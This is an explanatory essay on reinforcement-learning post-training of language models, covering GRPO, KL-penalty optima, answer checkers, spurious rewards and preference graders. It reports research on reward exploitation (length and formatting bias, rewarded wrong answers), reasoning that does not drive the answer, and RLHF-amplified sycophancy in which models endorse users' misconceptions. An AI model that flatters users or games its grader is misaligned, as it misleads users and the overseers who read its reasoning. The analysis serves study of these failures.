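Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives small differences between them the same weight as large ones. Suppose all eight responses are right, and the reward model scores two of them 1.01 and the other six 1.00. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if a checker had accepted two responses and rejected six. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, then changes the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would.

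*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division for another reason, that it gives some problems more weight than others. Ignoring signs, the advantages for a problem solved once in eight attempts add up to 66 per cent of the total for a problem solved four times in eight if the division is kept, and 44 per cent if it is dropped. The paper calls this a bias, though a developer may want extra weight on hard problems. The resulting method is known as Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

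Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is exactly the size of the training update. GRPO divides by this number, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

### Where training would end under a KL penalty

The formulas so far describe single steps. To work out where many steps would lead, it helps to add a term that developers have traditionally included in RLHF. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the starting model, and it takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

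average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and positive otherwise.

The best possible policy has a simple form, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Define a candidate policy π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
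2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this for the reward in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula holds for any reward, so it shows how training with each grader would change the model if training worked perfectly.

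### The optimum under a checker

When the reward is 0 or 1, every accepted response gains the same factor, e^(1/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the new success rate is

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With an initial success rate of p = 0.1 and a penalty strength of β = 0.5, the success rate rises to 0.45. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.2 would raise it to 0.94. If p = 0, the success rate stays at 0 whatever the value of β, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

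GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) works out the consequences for rewards of 0 and 1. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, a right response gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rare successes on hard problems therefore get a large push upwards, and rare failures on easy problems get a large push downwards. At p = 0.1, the gap between right and wrong responses is 3.33 in advantage but only 1 in raw reward. The same penalty therefore restrains GRPO much less. With β = 0.5, one round of ideal optimisation would raise the success rate to 0.99, compared with 0.45 using raw rewards.

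Mroueh proved that if such rounds settle at a stable success rate, that rate will be higher than the starting rate, unless the starting rate was 0 or 1. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.1, the average success rate on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent, and it hardly moved on problems where it had started at zero. The direction of change matches the theory, but the increase was smaller than predicted. With β this small, the formula predicts near-certain success on any problem the model could sometimes solve. Some shortfall is unsurprising, since Mroueh trained for a single pass and tested on new problems.

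A language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so p is seldom zero. But the checker can reward a success only if the policy produces one during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B went from producing it in 3.5 per cent of samples to 99.9 per cent, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5 per cent to only 10 per cent. If samples are drawn in groups of eight, a behaviour with a 3.5 per cent chance would appear in about one group in four, and one with a 0.5 per cent chance in about one group in 26.

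Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after training. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on the quotation, it started at 43 per cent, and training then raised that to 100 per cent. The obstacle was therefore the low starting probability, not the model's size.

Partial credit can overcome this obstacle. The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it solved 4 per cent of the time. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate to 10 per cent, while training with a language model that gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92 per cent. Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, so training can favour those that come closest to a solution. A reward model also gives failed attempts different scores, but that helps only if the scores track progress. The researchers built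 their grader around the known solution to one problem, which is far easier than grading partial progress in general.

### Style and errors at the optimum

Training with a checker multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor, so the odds between them do not change. Suppose the starting model gives clear right answers 8 per cent of the time and terse right answers 2 per cent of the time. At the optimum with β = 0.5, these become 36 and 9 per cent. Clear right answers are still four times as common as terse ones, so in this ideal case a check on correctness alone does not change the mix of styles among right answers.

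If the checker accepts a wrong answer, training raises that answer's probability by the same factor as a right one's. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

A reward model, by contrast, changes the odds between any two responses to which it gives different scores. With the scores from the earlier example and β = 0.5, the odds of the clear right answer against the terse one rise by a factor of e^(0.8/0.5), or about 5, and those of the fluent wrong answer against the clear right one rise by a factor of 2.2. If the reward model scores a response one unit too high, the response's odds against any correctly scored alternative are e^(1/β) times what they should be. That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Weakening the penalty by lowering β therefore magnifies the effect of the reward model's errors along with that of its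 accurate scores.

A weak penalty exaggerates real preferences too. In the earlier example, seven people in ten preferred one condolence letter, and the score gap was 0.85. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the more popular letter by 7/3, which matches the split in opinion if the two letters were equally likely before training. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800, and the model almost never writes the letter that three people in ten preferred.

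The two graders also produce different ideal policies as β approaches zero. With a checker, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with its rejected responses removed and the rest kept in the same proportions. Dymetman (2026) calls this the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. With a reward model that has a single top-scoring response, all the probability moves to that response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because maximising an average gives no reason to keep the second-best response.

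With a checker, setting β to exactly zero removes the tie-breaker between a policy that always repeats one right answer and a policy that keeps the starting model's full variety, so both score the same.

### Why real training departs from the formula

Many current runs use little or no KL penalty. DAPO omits it because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *SAGE* (2026) lists several other projects that removed or altered it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In the ideal formula, a β that small would multiply the odds of success by e^1000. The penalty can hardly have determined where that training ended, so the number and size of the steps must have mattered more.

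Removing the penalty can make training collapse. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this happened easily, and that even a β of 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suspected that their type of problem partly caused the collapse.

Even when GRPO includes the penalty, it converges to policies that do not follow this optimum's exponential formula, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025). As a policy concentrates on one response, the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the reward gains weight relative to the penalty.

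Most systems also limit each step through clipping. This removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20 per cent, above its value when the policy wrote the response. Clipping restrains rare choices more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent would reach 100 per cent before it met the limit. When DAPO raised the upper limit to 28 per cent, the policy's responses became more varied.

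The claim that a checker leaves the relative odds of right answers unchanged fails most clearly in practice. Ordinary gradient steps favour whichever right answer is already more common, because the model produces it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on problems with several distinct solutions, using checkers that also identified which solution each response used. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two right responses to the same problem were less likely to use different solutions after training than before. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

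The researchers then stored one example of each solution the model had found and trained on all the stored examples equally, alongside the usual updates. Both accuracy and variety improved. This supports their explanation, because the change breaks the link between how common a solution is and how much the model trains on it.

A weak penalty can also favour narrow policies when the network cannot represent the ideal one. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in an example with three valid responses. One gives valid responses 93 per cent of the time and closely follows the filtered model's proportions. The other gives valid responses 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the narrow policy scores higher on the objective, because its 5-percentage-point gain in validity outweighs the penalty for lost variety.

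The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the effect with a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answers made up 12.8 per cent of accepted answers, and the ideal formula predicts that training leaves this share unchanged. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5 per cent, because making a wrong answer less likely on the problems where the checker rejected it also made it less likely on the problem where the checker accepted it.

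When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, nothing pushed its probability down. Its share averaged 16 per cent after training, but runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, so the average is weak evidence of an increase. With steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When every problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

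## What does training against known answers teach?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero offers an unusually direct view of what an answer checker teaches, because DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to two rule-based scores, one for a right answer and one for using the tags. Neither score depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human examples might limit the methods the model would try.

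### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained and lacked

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. This is most likely because longer attempts were right more often, so training reinforced them. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, length and accuracy both jumped. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. At one stage, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often in these checks.

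Nothing in the reward penalised the model's poor readability or its mixing of Chinese and English. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, so if anything the checker had favoured the mixture. The scores of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the finished DeepSeek-R1 show what else the reward had left out:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
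| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a language model) | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests, judged by a language model) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The low IFEval score reflects DeepSeek's choice of training problems, since a checker could also have rewarded the model for following those instructions. An answer checker could not have graded responses to the general requests in the last two rows. The later training stages made the model pleasant to use but somewhat reduced its accuracy in science and on one of the mathematics tests.

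DeepSeek credits pretraining with much of the underlying ability. The base model had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than that.

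### Creating ability or making it reliable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training against known answers (RLVR). It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, coding and visual problems. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

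Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30 per cent of attempts and a hard one in 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. The average success rate rises from 15.5 to 47.5 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the easy one and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the hard one, while the trained model never solves the hard one. Such losses are plausible because a solution with a 1 per cent chance appears in only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts. Training therefore seldom reinforces it, and updates made for other problems can make it even less likely.

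Yue and colleagues also found that the AIME problems a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. On just two problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled what the base model already tended to write. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning fine-tuned on solutions R1 had written, kept solving substantially more problems than its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that existing RLVR methods make a model better at finding solutions already within its range, while distillation can extend that range.

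### How much pass@k can settle

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance. The general pattern therefore looks real, though the AIME sample is tiny.

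Pass@k cannot distinguish a solution the model can never produce from one it produces very rarely. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two. With 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly fail, so training would look like it had created a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model would almost certainly succeed, and the same training would seem only to have made an existing ability more reliable. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rarely a model can solve a problem and still count as able to solve it.

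Whether a drop in pass@256 matters also depends on the user. Someone who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1 and loses nothing if pass@256 falls. A user with a program that tests each attempt can make use of rare successes and may prefer the base model on hard problems. The drop matters to a developer who plans more reinforcement learning, since later training can reinforce only what the model still produces.

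### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop training too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, tested this in *ProRL* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the run stable, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. But pass@128 stayed flat or fell on several mathematics benchmarks, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest.

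Training for longer does not achieve this by itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run whose score on competitive programming problems suddenly collapsed. The developers recovered by resetting both the reference model and the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running statistics on past updates. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account that would reconcile the findings. In this account, early training narrows the model's range by concentrating probability on solutions it already favours, and longer training can widen the range again if the model has not become too narrow to explore. To prevent the narrowing, the paper considers learning only from responses that score below their group's average. Making those responses less likely spreads their probability across all the alternatives instead of concentrating it on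 one successful solution.

The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite of what Yue and colleagues concluded, for training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. Practising on easier problems might raise a model's success rate on a hard one enough for a checker to start rewarding its answers.

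Some evidence also supports a middle position, that training combines old skills into something the model could not do before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, so that none could have appeared in pretraining data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a reward based on how close its answer came to the right number. After training, its reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. The researchers attribute this to the model already being accurate at single steps and learning to chain them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not pass the same mark. The result does not contradict that of Yue and colleagues, who used hundreds of attempts, a much higher bar than 16.

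All these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. When Yue and colleagues compared algorithms, they used 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so a run of a few hundred steps would involve scoring a few hundred thousand responses. Beam's training used more than 100 million attempts. The evidence fits the view that short runs mainly make existing ability more reliable, and that longer and more varied runs can add to it where the model starts out weak. We can infer little from these experiments about what the largest runs teach.

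### When a coin toss replaces the checker

If RLVR mostly brings out ability the model already has, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with right answers. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

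| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

For Qwen, rewards assigned at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewards for correct answers. The same random rewards did little for other families of models, and sometimes harmed them. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. Even for Qwen, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data had been collected. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

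Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the model's score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent, which helps to explain why the effect did not carry over. Code cannot be the whole explanation, because the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before when the researchers rewarded the chosen wrong answers only in responses without Python.

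### Why random rewards can help

The improvement from random rewards is harder to explain with GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a coin toss sets the reward, training is as likely to discourage a right response as to encourage it, and the effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping. Clipping restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so many random updates strengthen the model's common habits. When they removed clipping, their main runs no longer showed the improvement, though scores in some runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

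If the model had already seen the benchmark problems in training, that would explain why those common habits led to right answers. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent, often without enough of the question to work it out. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen could not reproduce the missing text of any problem from a benchmark released after Qwen2.5. On the freshly generated arithmetic, rewards for right answers brought steady improvement, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops a similar hypothesis, that such rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

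Some of the improvement may come from starting scores that were too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the scores they had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a paper understates the starting score, a model that has only learned to present its answers properly can appear to have learned mathematics.

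Neither clipping nor contamination seems to be a sufficient explanation, though. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it was too small to be a useful learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in some Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that random rewards harm an accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. This helps explain which models escape damage, but it explains less clearly why some improve.

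Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, where memorised answers could not help. They compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on data chosen for quality and for particular tasks. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. With responses written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one 13.7. With responses written by the earlier version, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The gains therefore depended on which version was being trained as well as on which had written the responses.

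The prompt mattered too. A slightly later version of OLMo 2 trained on questions made of random tokens. When these came with a normal instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 per cent. In a related experiment, Clay and colleagues found that random rewards could improve a capable model when it trained only on mathematics, but damaged its abilities when it trained on a broad mixture of requests. The narrow set had 100 prompts and the broad set 10,000, so the number of prompts may account for part of the difference.

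In one condition of these experiments, one run raised the later version of OLMo 2 from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The effects of random rewards varied widely between runs, so a developer could identify the successful run only by testing them all against known answers.

The 7.7-point difference between 29.1 and 21.4 doesn't measure how much Qwen learned from the right answers, because the two kinds of reward seem to have worked differently. With right answers, the share of solutions containing code first rose and then fell, as the model became more accurate without it. Testing on problems newer than the model's training data gives a better measure of what models learn from right answers, ideally with several families of models and a run on random rewards for comparison.

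### Right answers without useful reasoning

A checker that rewards only the final answer gives no separate credit for sound reasoning. In the hand-checked AIME solutions, there were two problems for which none of the trained model's correct answers had sound reasoning behind them, and such a checker would still have rewarded those answers.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of the written reasoning. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. They compared the probability of its original answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning, and averaged the differences. A score of zero means the reasoning made no difference to the answer. For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave what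 remained to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. Reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle generally improved its accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18 puzzles, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. When it learned to rearrange matrices, for instance, its reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its accuracy rose. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points.

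In many of the other cases, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. Where both measures ended very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. A low score for causal importance also doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show, because a model that finds the answer early and spends the rest of its response checking it will score low too. But in either case, anyone who reads the reasoning to find out how a model reached its answer could be misled. Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

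### Checkable instructions and missing facts

Checking whether a response meets a constraint leaves a similar gap, because the check doesn't measure the response's overall quality. If a user asks for a condolence letter in exactly three paragraphs, a checker that counts paragraphs gives full marks to three dull sentences on separate lines. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) found that training on such constraints made models better at obeying them but could lower the general quality of their answers. The models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task itself.

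Facts are hard to teach this way for a different reason. If a model never gives the correct birthplace of an obscure composer, every response in the group gets a reward of 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. Practice on other questions is unlikely to help, because a model can't work out one composer's birthplace from another's the way it can reuse a method of calculation on a new problem. Clay and colleagues report that detailed enough partial credit can teach even behaviour the starting model almost never shows. But a grader that gives credit for each correct letter of a birthplace is supplying the fact itself, and it would be much simpler to fine-tune the model on a sentence that contains it.

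DeepSeek's results are consistent with this limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 30.3 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 answered 30.1 per cent. The rating in competitive programming rose from 1,444 to 2,029 between the two models. The comparison is loose because the training between them included supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards as well as answer checking. A checker can reinforce a fact that the model sometimes guesses correctly, but it gives the same reward whether the model knew the answer or was lucky.

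## What does training against a preference grader teach?

There is no single correct condolence letter, but most people who read two can say which they would rather send. That choice reflects the whole letter, including whether it suits the occasion, keeps to the requested length and sounds sincere. Labellers weigh qualities such as warmth and brevity each time they choose, without having to state how much each one counts. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of these choices can learn patterns that nobody wrote down and pass them on to the policy. Some are patterns the developer hoped for, while others come from the labellers' habits and blind spots.

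### Learning what people want from an answer

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project was an early success. The researchers used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and it predicts human judgements poorly. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers instead collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries and fitted a reward model to them. They then used this model to train a policy that had already learned to imitate the writers' summaries.

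Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against a preference grader to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had learned only by imitation, 43 per cent of the time. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45 per cent of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained against the grader and to 23 per cent of the posters' own. This model's biggest advantage over imitation was in covering a post's important points. It also summarised news articles well, although its training had used only Reddit posts, so it had learned something about summarising in general.

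Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train InstructGPT to handle almost any request. When it had to work from a supplied text, it made up information in 21 per cent of responses, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. When each model was compared with the same baseline, labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses 73 per cent of the time, the FLAN model's 30 per cent and the T0 model's 27 per cent. The FLAN and T0 models learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grader, but it does suggest that standard academic tasks leave out much of what customers ask for. InstructGPT still had faults, such as giving long, hedged answers to simple questions and overlooking false premises.

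In a more recent case, DeepSeek-R1, the last stage of training introduced reward models for helpfulness and safety. That stage raised the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score by about 25 points and its ArenaHard score by about 17, but barely changed its results in mathematics and coding. The gains can't all be attributed to the reward models, because the stage also used rule-based checks. Language models judged both tests and also supplied the preferences used to train the helpfulness model, so part of the gain may reflect preferences common to language models.

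### Feedback guided by written principles

Deciding when to refuse a request means weighing the user's wish for help against the harm that help might do. A program can detect a refusal, but it can't tell whether the request deserved one. Anthropic's constitutional AI method of 2022 gives this judgement to a language model that works from written principles:

1. The policy writes two responses to a request that could lead to harm.
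2. A language model receives the request, both responses and one of the principles, which might ask for the less harmful response.
3. The model chooses between the responses, and the probability it gives each option becomes the training label.
4. Developers fit a reward model to these labels and train the policy against it.

Anyone can read the principles, and revising a sentence is much quicker than retraining a team of labellers. But a model applying a principle about harm relies mostly on the idea of harm it learned in its own training. Developers can also combine human and AI feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 learned about helpfulness from people and about harmlessness from AI judgements.

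Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" describes an experiment that used a written instruction to change an existing grader's choices, without collecting new labels. Before each conversation, the researchers added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of several responses, it chose less sycophantic ones with this exchange than without it.

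### Length and formatting

Longer responses win more often than shorter ones in preference data. They often deserve to, because they cover more. But a reward model can detect length much more easily than completeness, so it may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length in the data.

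When the KL penalty is weak, training can amplify a slight preference among labellers. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal letters 55 per cent of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a policy that wrote the longer letter half the time before training would write it 88 per cent of the time at the optimum.

Length affected the results even in the summarisation project, although the researchers had tried to limit its effect by using only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over imitation. After the researchers controlled for length, labellers still preferred this model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

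Formatting can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the features reward models can favour. A little mislabelled data is enough to cause the problem. In an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 0.7 per cent of the training pairs contained the same response in bold and in plain text, with the bold version wrongly labelled as better. Another 1.4 per cent gave lists a similar false advantage. The resulting reward model preferred bold versions 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent of the time. When two responses differ only in formatting, a reward model can fit the label only by scoring the formatting itself.

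### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can start with labellers' preferences. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how each feature affected the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a labeller would prefer a response, although no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also tended to prefer truthful responses.

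The reward model learned both preferences too. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually beat the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar reward model to choose each endorsement from 4,096 attempts.

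Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's comments on users' arguments came to depend more on whether users said they liked the arguments, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

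In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate that light optimisation should increase agreement with a false belief when responses endorsing the belief score higher on average than responses correcting it. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.5 higher than every correction. At the optimum, it would endorse the mistake 40 per cent of the time with β = 0.5 and 97 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. A model that already corrects the mistake almost every time is protected only if this penalty is strong enough. If it started at 1 per cent, it would reach only 3 per cent with β = 0.5, but 60 per cent with β = 0.1.

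Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect therefore depends on which questions the training includes, which could explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

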